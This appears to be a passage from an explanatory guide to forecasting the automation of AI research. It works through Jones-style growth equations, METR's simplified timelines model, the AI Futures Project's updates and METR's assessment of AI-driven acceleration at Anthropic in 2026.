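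The threshold depends on r. If r were 1.8, which is within the range of earlier estimates, 9 per cent per point would be enough to reach it. The current calibration is consistent with either a weak loop or one close to the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating u from spending. If effective AI labour is C^γ × K, where K is the compute used to run AI researchers, then u equals γ times K's share of research spending. Older data from Epoch AI imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. Reaching the threshold would require at least half of all research spending to go to running AI researchers. At a share of 10 per cent, m would be only 0.1 to 0.2. The labs do not publish this share, though it would be one of the most useful numbers for a forecaster.

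### When agents run out of easy improvements

The loop equations assume that AI help makes all research faster, but agents working alone may find the easy improvements quickly and then get stuck. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares them to orchard robots that pick low apples quickly but cannot reach the high ones, while people pick more slowly but can reach every apple.

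Let s be the share of apples within the agents' reach. People find unpicked apples at a rate h for each unit of money spent on them, and agents at a rate a. After spending x on people and y on agents, the share of apples left is

s · e^(−hx − ay) + (1 − s) · e^(−hx).

Agent spending appears only in the first term, so it can't reduce the second. Suppose agents can reach 40 per cent of the apples and search ten times as cheaply as people, with a = 1 and h = 0.1. The lab should then spend its first 1.8 units on agents, who pick a third of all the apples. Picking that many with people alone would have cost 4.1 units. Spending another 1.8 units on agents would yield only another 6 per cent of all the apples, so the lab should switch to people.

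In this model, one agent can match one person's work over a week even if two agents don't match two people. Cunningham and Shetty judged in early 2026 that agents could advance well-studied optimisation problems by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work before they stopped making progress.

A new generation of agents therefore brings a one-time jump in efficiency rather than permanently faster progress. People keep finding the same fraction of the remaining improvements per unit of spending as before. If new agents arrive regularly and each is a little more capable than the last, the jumps add up to extra growth, which lasts until the agents stop improving. For example, a 10 per cent gain in A with every generation, twice a year, would raise yearly growth from 3-fold to 3.6-fold.

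The acceleration becomes self-sustaining only if each generation's discoveries increase the next generation's capability by more than the previous increase. That depends on how many discoveries are just slightly too hard for the current agents. This is the same loop strength condition as before, except that the strength can change as capability grows.

METR (2026) tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible. METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1 per cent gain in speed. It then started six long agent runs from a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds and looked for the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become as cost-effective as the agent.

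After more than $10,000 of spending, the horizons were between zero and $3,000. At $3,000, the best agents had therefore gained about 1.2 per cent. Their progress then levelled off, as the model predicts. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, so a better setup could make the same gains cheaper, but METR does not expect it to raise the maximum by much.

The same test shows that the agents have become more capable. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but all of their gains were noise and disappeared when METR measured their final programs again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 per cent of the best models' changes.

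### The case for continued gains

Anthropic gives every new model the same program for training a small AI model and asks it to make the program faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

The 52-fold result agrees fairly well with the apple-picking model. If a person can make the program four times as fast in a day, it still has plenty of easy improvements left, whereas contestants had already broken the NanoGPT record 77 times. Cunningham and Shetty would expect large gains on fresh code and small ones at the frontier. Because each AI model started from the same program, the result also gives a measure of how quickly AI's reach is rising.

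Judgement about what to try next would matter more than speed for making the harder discoveries. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had chosen badly, and had models propose a next step from the same information. Another model, which knew how each session had ended, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's proposal to the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time. Because Anthropic selected for researchers' mistakes, these scores are weak evidence about whether AI has better judgement than researchers do. The improvement over the five months between the two models is more informative.

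In another experiment, AI agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Using $18,000 of compute, they closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Anthropic also argues that AI progress rarely depends on great discoveries and mostly comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is good at. If people only set directions, each can oversee far more work. Cunningham and Shetty leave out this kind of help because they count only what agents do alone. They also leave out the easy improvements that become available when a person makes a deep discovery. For example, the Muon optimiser cut NanoGPT training time by 21 per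 cent in 2024, and an advance like that gives agents new settings to tune.

Both accounts depend on how many improvements remain within reach of slightly better agents, and the public record is not very encouraging. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected seven long series of algorithmic records, including NanoGPT, chess engines and matrix multiplication. None showed a clear acceleration by August 2026. AI was credited in five NanoGPT records, but these made up a fairly small part of the total progress. Labs may have unpublished discoveries, so the record is better evidence about public problems than about frontier research.

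Projections are safest when they treat the two kinds of help separately. Assistance to researchers can enter through u, while the work of autonomous agents should count as a limited gain with each new model. A forecaster who adds a million AI researchers to the headcount assumes that these AI researchers never run out of improvements they can find.

Better algorithms can also make models cheaper to run, so a lab gets more AI labour from the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second loop could push the total loop strength above one even if the main loop falls short. But the second loop is weaker if agents stop finding improvements after a few thousand dollars of spending, because cheaper agents would mostly reach the same limit for less money.

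### Narrow and broad gains

AI could become much better at improving algorithms without improving as much at other work. Cunningham and colleagues separate a narrow capability, which feeds back into research, from a broad one, which determines economic output. Only the narrow capability belongs in the loop, so A could accelerate while AI's effect on the economy does not.

Such a split probably arises because some results are easier to check than others. An agent can test a faster training program within minutes and keep what works, but it may take months to learn whether a business plan or a new model design was good. Software security shows how quickly things can change when results are easy to check. METR found that the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 39 vulnerabilities between January and early August 2026, compared with six in all of 2025. AI had found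 at least 18 of the 39. Part of the rise may simply reflect how much money people have spent on searching.

The calibration uses the ECI as a proxy for both kinds of capability, even though the index is biased towards tidy problems. The true value of u will be lower than an estimate based on uplift on test-like tasks if a higher score reflects skills that research does not need, and higher if research ability rises faster than the index.

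It also affects what a forecaster can conclude from faster algorithmic progress. In the illustration with m at 0.3, effective compute grows 1.4 times as fast. If each doubling of effective compute then adds 30 per cent less broad capability than before, perhaps because good data for messy work are scarce, broad progress continues at about its old pace. Spillovers could help broad progress catch up, for instance if narrow research agents discovered a way for models to learn new jobs from very few examples.

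## Read how published forecasts combine the parts

Forecasting when AI will take over AI research requires an equation for how algorithmic efficiency (A) changes over time, projections of staff and chips, and a rule for how much research AI can do at each level of capability. Most published models use some version of Jones's law as the equation. They differ more in the rule, which is the part with the least data.

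### Models anchored to the human brain

Early forecasters such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs, then predicted when computers would be that powerful. In 2020, Cotra instead estimated how much compute it would take to train a system like the brain. Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 kept that approach and added AI's help with its own development. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a later forecast, Davidson split research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimated the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20 per cent of them and AI that can do them all. In his model, the share of tasks automated and the compute for experiments and for running AI systems determine the research input. A growth model with a positive diminishing returns exponent (β) converts that input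 into gains in A, which raise effective compute and allow AI to automate more tasks.

With Davidson's own settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he expected, and updated inputs give medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, uses the same method but also tracks how AI's effects on the wider economy feed back into AI progress. Its median settings give 2034.

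### METR's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa simplified the AI Futures Model to make it easier to understand and more robust. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026, has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the original, and took him about 15 hours. In the notation used so far, its research equation is

dA/dt = θ · (L / (1−f))^α · K^ζ · A^(1−β)

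where L is the number of human researchers, K is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so at f = 0.5 each of those tasks gets twice as much human labour. Kwa assumes that AI does its own share so fast that it never holds up the rest. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and compute, and their sum plays the part of the parallel-effort exponent (λ). Diminishing returns enter through β, exactly as in Jones's law.

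The other equation gives the automated share:

f / (1−f) = (A · K / E₅₀)^(1/W)

Here E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and W (which Kwa writes as 1/v) measures how slowly automation spreads. Effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^W to raise f from 50 to 73 per cent. As AI becomes more capable, f approaches 100 per cent but never reaches it.

| Quantity | Assumption |
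|---|---|
| Growth of A in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| f in January 2026 | 25 to 50 per cent |
| W | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's share of α + ζ | 12 to 35 per cent |
| Human researchers (L) | double every year until 2029, then grow 10 per cent a year |
| Compute (K) | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then about 2-fold, slowing to 1.25-fold by 2058 |

Kwa calls these educated guesses, based on other models and on asking around. They imply a return to research (r) between 0.8 and 3.3. Their midpoints give 1.4, close to the middle value of 1.3 estimated from the growth of A, staff and chips.

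### What 99 per cent automation takes

At the January 2026 midpoint of 37.5 per cent automation, f/(1−f) is 0.6. At 99 per cent automation it is 99, which is 165 times as high. With W at its midpoint of 2.85, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 165^2.85, or about 2 million, to reach 99 per cent. If A kept growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, effective compute would grow 13-fold a year and reach that level in 5.7 years, in autumn 2031.

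METR's median is about a year later, in the middle or second half of 2032, so diminishing returns and the slowdown in compute and hiring after 2029 outweigh the extra help from automation. If the equations are solved with every parameter at its midpoint, the growth of A falls from 5-fold a year to about 4.2-fold at the start of 2028 and 2.7-fold at the start of 2032, and automation reaches 99 per cent around the start of 2033.

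Automation does so little because α is small. At 99 per cent automation, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour, but with α at 0.21, discovery becomes only 2.6 times as fast. The loop strength (m) in this model is αf/(Wβ), which approaches 0.11 at the midpoints. Even the most favourable values in Kwa's ranges give only 0.78, so the acceleration never sustains itself. Even so, in most of his simulations A is at least 1,000 times higher by 2035, and research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher.

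In the sensitivity analysis, the date depends most on β and W. A β of 0.9 gives 2034, and the date reaches 2036 only if W is above about 3.6. Labour's share matters much less, because compute and automated labour both grow quickly and either can drive progress.

Kwa chose several assumptions to make the forecast conservative, but the Cobb–Douglas form makes it less so, because it lets enough compute replace any amount of labour. Lifland objected that infinite compute would then bring infinite progress with a fixed staff. Kwa replied that this is less absurd than it sounds, and that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period, too little for the choice of form to matter much.

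### How later evidence bears on 2032

Uplift for researchers in this model is 1/(1−f), so uplift minus one equals f/(1−f). The second equation implies that uplift minus one doubles at a fixed interval as long as effective compute grows at a fixed rate. The doubling time is 9 months at the midpoints, and varying W across its range gives 5 to 14 months. Researchers can therefore test the model fairly directly with surveys of uplift.

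Technical workers in METR's 2026 survey put the value of AI help at 1.3-fold in March 2025 and 2-fold a year later. Subtracting one leaves 0.3 and 1, which implies a doubling every 7 months. At that rate, uplift would reach 100, equivalent to 99 per cent automation, at the start of 2030. But the same workers expected only 2.5-fold by March 2027, which implies a doubling every 20 months and would delay the milestone to 2037.

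If one estimate of Anthropic's progress is even roughly right, the simple model's date of 2032 for 99 per cent automation is too late for that company. With its parameters at their midpoints, the model has AI making discovery about 1.2 times as fast in November 2026. After METR's assessment of Anthropic that month, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI had made the company's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. The model reaches 1.7 only with nearly every relevant parameter at the edge of its range. Kwa could not test the model against earlier years, because AI did very little of the research before 2025.

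### Coding, taste and experiments

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner of the AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model on 31 December 2025. It separates coding from research taste, two skills that Kwa combines. Coding lets a lab set up experiments faster. Research taste is the ability to choose directions, pick the right experiments and learn from the results. The difference matters when chips are scarce, because better taste gets more out of each experiment and faster coding does not.

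The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, which could replace a lab's whole coding staff while using no more than 5 per cent of its compute. The forecasters estimate when it will arrive by choosing the time horizon it would need, extrapolating METR's trend to find the effective compute required, and simulating how fast effective compute grows. Coding labour, research taste and experiment compute produce research effort (R), and each further gain in A takes more research effort than the last. The next milestone is a Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches the best human researcher's, so that the lab no longer needs people for AI research.

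Labour and experiment compute combine through a CES function with a median elasticity of about 0.87, slightly below the Cobb–Douglas value of 1. With equal weights, ten times the labour raises effort 2.9-fold instead of 3.2-fold, so the two models differ little over this range. Under CES, adding labour alone can raise effort at most about 100-fold, and approaching that limit takes enormous amounts of labour.

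After full automation, the pace depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The forecasters isolate this effect by ignoring further gains in coding and compute. In the median case of their newer model, each doubling of uplift then takes 20 per cent longer than the one before. If the first took a month, ten doublings would take 26 months. In the forecast behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so ten would take just over three months. The newer model gives a 38 per cent chance that doublings get shorter and a 17 per cent chance that they shorten at least as fast as in *AI 2027*.

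The weakest part is the link between time horizon and coding ability. METR points out that one parameter, which controls how much easier each doubling of the horizon gets, can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo found that replacing his accelerating trend with a plain exponential delayed the predicted arrival by five years, to 2034. A plain exponential with the faster doubling time of recent models gave 2030.

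### Why the date moved by five years

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, from April 2025, summarised a scenario in which coding agents would substantially boost AI research in 2027, pass the human level around the middle of that year and lead to superintelligence by early 2028. With Lifland's median parameters, the model behind the scenario put the arrival of a superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, in January 2027. The AI Futures Model puts it in December 2031.

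| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute counted as an input | 1 year |
| New parameter values, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |

Part of the two-year delay arose because the old model accidentally left out diminishing returns. In that model, AI that permanently doubled research effort also permanently doubled the growth rate of A, as if β were zero. With a positive β, the extra growth would have faded. The old model also overestimated the uplift from AI systems that were only partway to a superhuman coder, and a bug caused about half of that error.

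Only about seven months of the five years came from the time horizon at 80 per cent success growing more slowly than Lifland's parameters implied. Most of the rest came from changes to what the model included and to its assumed growth in compute and staff.

Lifland adjusted the new model's output by judgement, moving his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to 2032, partly to allow for unknown mistakes and partly to account for data. The model assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms. Lifland expects that modelling data separately would push the forecast slightly later, especially if labs cannot fully rely on synthetic text.

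### Extrapolating uplift minus one

By August 2026, the team wanted an anchor that did not depend on choosing a time horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* later used data from inside OpenAI to illustrate the problem. In that data, the horizon at 80 per cent success was falling further behind the *AI 2027* curve. Kokotajlo had set his requirement at one year of work, or 2,000 hours, at the same success rate. Reaching that from OpenAI's 16 minutes on real tasks would take almost 13 doublings, or more than four years at four months per doubling.

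Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolate coding uplift instead. They subtract one because an uplift of 1 means no effect, so what remains is the gain from AI. If the gain doubles repeatedly from 0.25, uplift goes from 1.25 to 1.5, 2, 3 and 5. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling of the gain every 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19:

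log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 = 21 months,

which gives May 2028.

Kokotajlo's 5-month doubling time is partly a compromise. In Anthropic's staff surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled about every two months. Adjusting for Mythos Preview, which was unusually capable for its release date, lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose a longer figure because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt thought progress had been slower.

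A constant doubling time leaves out any slowdown from harder research, scarcer chips or tasks that resist automation. If each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last, the first four take 5, 6, 7.2 and 8.6 months, and the remaining quarter of a doubling takes about 2.6 months, for a total of about 29 months. The 20 per cent is only an illustration here, because the AI Futures Model uses that figure for a later stage.

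| Change to Kokotajlo's medians | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last | 4.25 | 29 | January 2029 |
| Each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last | 4.25 | 18 | February 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.3 | 6.0 | 30 | February 2029 |
| Uplift has to reach 32 | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |
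| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |

The slowdown adds eight months here, and it adds more for later milestones. An uplift of 100, equivalent to Kwa's 99 per cent automation, would take 33 months with constant doubling times and 59 months with lengthening ones.

In the full AI Futures Model, by contrast, doubling times gradually shorten. The automated share of coding follows an S-shaped curve that levels off slightly above 100 per cent, so AI eventually does every coding task. As the human share approaches zero, uplift rises steeply. In Kwa's model, the curve levels off at exactly 100 per cent, so a small human share always remains. Nobody has data on the last few per cent of tasks, so the choice of ceiling is a matter of judgement.

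The August update also allowed for retraining time. A better training method helps AI researchers only after the lab has used it to train a new model, but the earlier version applied each improvement immediately. If a training run takes three months, a discovery made just after it starts may not be used until the next run. Adding this delay hardly affects the projected date of the Automated Coder, but it makes very fast progress after full automation less likely.

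### Where diminishing returns enter each model

| Model | Holds constant | Lets diminish | Omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | compute requirement based on the brain | returns to research | benchmark trends |
| GATE, 2025 | compute requirement based on the brain | returns to research | benchmark trends |
| *AI 2027* forecast, 2025 | research needed per doubling of A, until AI replaces coders | returns to research after that point | experiment compute |
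| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | ratio of data progress to algorithmic progress | returns to research, value of labour without compute, growth of inputs | automation of hardware research and the wider economy |
| METR's simpler model, February 2026 | β, W and the returns to labour and compute | returns to research, growth of inputs | research taste, the wider economy, separate data limits |
| Uplift minus one, August 2026 | doubling time of the gain | nothing | separate inputs |

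A forecast can include diminishing returns (a positive β) and still give an early date. The AI Futures Model includes them, but for much of 2026 it gave earlier dates than METR's simpler model because it also allows for full automation and improving research taste.

### Four sets of dates

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
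| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | probably 2027 | probably 2027 |

(All are the forecasters' own medians after adjusting the model's output, except that the November update gives a likely year.)

The April change came mostly from evidence. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added METR's revised tasks and results for new models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a fixed four-month doubling time, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

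The forecasting method changed more in August than at any time since December, but the dates changed little. Lifland and colleagues combined the time horizon, uplift and the revenue of the leading AI company, and found it encouraging that all three gave similar answers. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the level of each measure that would count as an Automated Coder. Halstead's forecast, included for the first time, had a median of January 2029. Since August, the forecasts have also assumed that development goes as fast as is technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown.

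In November, new evidence contradicted the model. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would make progress at least 1.7 times as fast by then. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded with several simple extrapolations and a filtered version of the model:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
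| Straight-line trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential trend in self-reported labour uplift | mid-2028 |
| Trend in the share of tasks automated at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Trend in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The simple extrapolations leave out both diminishing returns and any further speed-up from automation. The filtered model includes both, but it relies on runs that were very unlikely before filtering. In the typical run that passes the filter, AI already has the taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. If the model was wrong for some other reason, such as its treatment of coding, filtering keeps runs with the right speed-up but the wrong cause, and their dates for later milestones are of little value. Also requiring runs to match a 1.2-fold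 speed-up in May gives a later date. Lifland and colleagues examined several possible causes of the model's failure without reaching a firm conclusion.

### The dispute over 2027

Extra experiment compute could account for part of Anthropic's acceleration. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a lab should buy more compute for experiments when its researchers become more productive. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast without more AI help. If Anthropic increased its experiment compute in this way, attributing nearly all the acceleration to AI labour overstates the feedback, and future progress depends more on the supply of chips.

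Tadepalli also doubts that AI has given researchers the very large speed-ups that would explain the acceleration without extra compute. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, he calculates, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best models. The calculation implies that research speed rises with roughly the square root of headcount, so a sevenfold speed-up is equivalent to having 49 times the staff. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40 per cent of headcount to keep frontier models. By the same rule, that implies a speed-up of only 1.3 times. However, OpenAI asked them to compare frontier models with GPT-5.2, so this figure excludes whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

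Combining the factor of 1.24 from compute with the 1.10 to 1.12 for AI labour that Tadepalli derives from OpenAI's answers gives overall progress about 1.4 times as fast as before. Tadepalli expects AI labour's true contribution to be somewhat higher than the OpenAI figure. METR's best estimate of the overall speedup at Anthropic was about 2, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3. Data on Anthropic's experiment compute would help most to settle the disagreement, but neither side has published any.

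An automated AI researcher also might not lead quickly to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The November update gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that such AI arrives before 2028. Tadepalli objects that evidence about AI research does not show how quickly AI can learn other work, where good data may be hard to collect. The AI Futures Model converts research ability into general ability only very roughly, as its creators acknowledge, so its dates for general ability are less reliable than its dates for AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, puts the chance that even an automated AI researcher arrives in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

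## Check a projection against the record

As long as research effort (R) keeps growing at its old rate, a fixed doubling time and a model with diminishing returns fit the record equally well. To tell them apart, a forecaster needs a record of research effort and a period in which either the pace of progress or the growth of effort changed. Writing the projection down beforehand, with the measure, the date and the rule for which models count, also helps, because a forecaster can make almost any curve fit once the results are known.

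Anthropic has been through such a period since October 2025, and outsiders have examined it from the inside.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes at length METR's description of its access, which covered benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

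The central measurement is a comparison of two slopes. Anthropic calculates its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for its models. METR found that since October 2025 this index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, the company made about as much progress as it had previously made in two. The recent points include three internal models whose training finished between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

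Overall, METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. This range is wider than the interval for the index because it also accounts for the possibility that the index measures capability poorly.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (T), the obvious alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration. It had figures for the compute used in many parts of Anthropic's training. Anthropic did use more compute than a year earlier, but it had also been adding compute before October 2025. At the industry's rates of fivefold yearly growth in T and threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency (A), effective compute grows 15-fold a year. To make it grow 1.9 times as fast without faster gains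 in A, a developer would have to raise T 57-fold in a year.

METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though it considers this number very uncertain (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). On a logarithmic scale, 80 per cent of a doubling is a 1.74-fold speedup from AI, and the remaining 20 per cent is a 1.15-fold speedup from everything else. The AI speedup is close to the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project used in its November forecast.

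Part of the case that AI caused the acceleration is that the index turned upward around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, but 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers AI risk, explains why those causes are less convincing explanations for the months since. A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a single breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not easily have sustained it for a year. One researcher told METR that Anthropic was finding promising directions because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

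The staff surveys are weaker evidence. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier. METR gave these estimates very little weight because people answered with little thought and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information.

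Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative before the report of about 100 pages was released. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, is quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) as accepting that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. Outsiders can still scrutinise the index result fairly well, but the 80 per cent figure rests largely on METR's judgement, and METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

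### Twice as fast as what?

A ratio of two growth rates depends as much on the earlier rate as on the later one. According to Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score from any company began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so almost all of it comes after that change. If Anthropic followed the rest of the field, the pace in 2026 was about 3.6 times that of 2022 and 2023.

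Anthropic may not have followed the field's trend, though. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic was catching up or because its rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests.

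To avoid a flattering baseline, Anthropic's safety policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra reads the evidence as showing that Anthropic has passed twice that rate. A few days after her post, the company said that it had met the threshold, citing expected future models as well as its overall rate of progress.

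### Can returns diminish while progress accelerates?

Faster progress does not show that diminishing returns have gone away. The growth rate of A is θ · R^λ / A^β, so it can double at any value of the diminishing returns exponent (β) if effort rises enough, though how much effort that takes depends on β.

The ECI follows effective compute, so if T keeps growing at the same rate, faster growth in A has to account for the whole speedup. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms contribute 60 to 80 per cent of overall progress. A would then have to grow 2.1 to 2.5 times as fast as before to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast.

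Take the lower end, rounded to 2, and suppose that A used to triple every year. At twice the growth rate it rises ninefold in a year. To be growing at that speed at the end of the year, the lab needs effort to have risen by a factor of

(2 × 9^β)^(1/λ).

| Parallel-effort exponent (λ) | β | Yearly rise in effort on the old trend | Rise in effort during the fast year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | 2-fold |
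| 1 | 0.5 | 1.7-fold | 6-fold |
| 1 | 1 | 3-fold | 18-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3-fold | 36-fold |

All four rows produce the same acceleration. Only a measurement of effort can separate them.

As a rough check, suppose that staff and chips together tripled effort over the year. The first row would then require effort to have grown more slowly than it would have from staff and chips alone. The second row would require AI help to double effort again, which a 3.5-fold uplift for researchers would provide under Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour. The third row would require AI help to multiply effort by six, but with the same weight even the 12-fold productivity from the staff polls would supply only a factor of 3.9. The last row would require a factor of 12, which is even harder to believe.

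So if progress did double in speed and stay at that speed for a year, a return to research (r) of about 2 fits better than the r of 1 in the third and fourth rows. This is weak evidence about r and even weaker evidence about β. At METR's lower figure of 1.3, effort would have to rise only about sevenfold in the third row, and an uplift of 4.5 would cover AI's part of that. Better data or a shift of compute into reinforcement learning could also have raised A without a matching rise in measured effort.

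METR started from a similar argument that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because diminishing returns and the dependence on compute would probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast. It did not observe strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, but rapid growth in AI labour could have hidden them. The records METR saw, including algorithmic efficiency and headcount, are the right kind of data for estimating r. Publishing them as yearly growth rates would help more than publishing another benchmark chart.

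### A bigger model or a faster trend?

Toby Ord made what 80,000 Hours considers the strongest objection to the index result. Mythos came from a much larger training run than Anthropic's earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a jump in ability that does not repeat by itself. After allowing for that jump, he finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast.

Anthropic's published numbers fit this reading well. Its frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6 gained 13.6 index points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, equal to five months of progress at the old rate. Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above the trend. If each doubling of effective compute adds 4.5 points, a training run 2.4 times as large as the trend implied would explain Mythos Preview's entire gap.

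If the underlying pace had not changed, a jump of five months would make the average for the following year 1.4 times the old rate, well short of the 1.9 that METR measured. Adding the same jump to Ord's growth of 1.4 gives about 1.8. His account therefore explains nearly all of METR's measurement, but it still includes a real acceleration.

There are good replies to this objection. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, points out that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence other than the scores, which were the only part Anthropic allowed it to publish. The unpublished evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously. METR also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and with some models left out, and almost every version gave roughly a twofold speed-up. Tadepalli checked the result using public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended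 up convinced.

METR's finding about training compute is also relevant to the objection, because a jump in model size is a jump in T. The two can be reconciled if total training compute grew smoothly while Anthropic put an unusual share of it into one model. But developers always add compute in large steps, so a forecaster who excludes every large training run as a special case also excludes part of the long-run trend.

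AI capabilities can jump and start improving faster at the same time, as they did when language models were followed by reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI's *have ai capabilities accelerated* found that three measures of capability were best fit by separate straight lines for the two kinds of model. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. A fourth measure, an index made from a machine learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

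The combined revenue of several companies can accelerate even when each company grows at a steady rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. Over those years OpenAI grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As the faster-growing company becomes a larger share of the total, the total grows faster.

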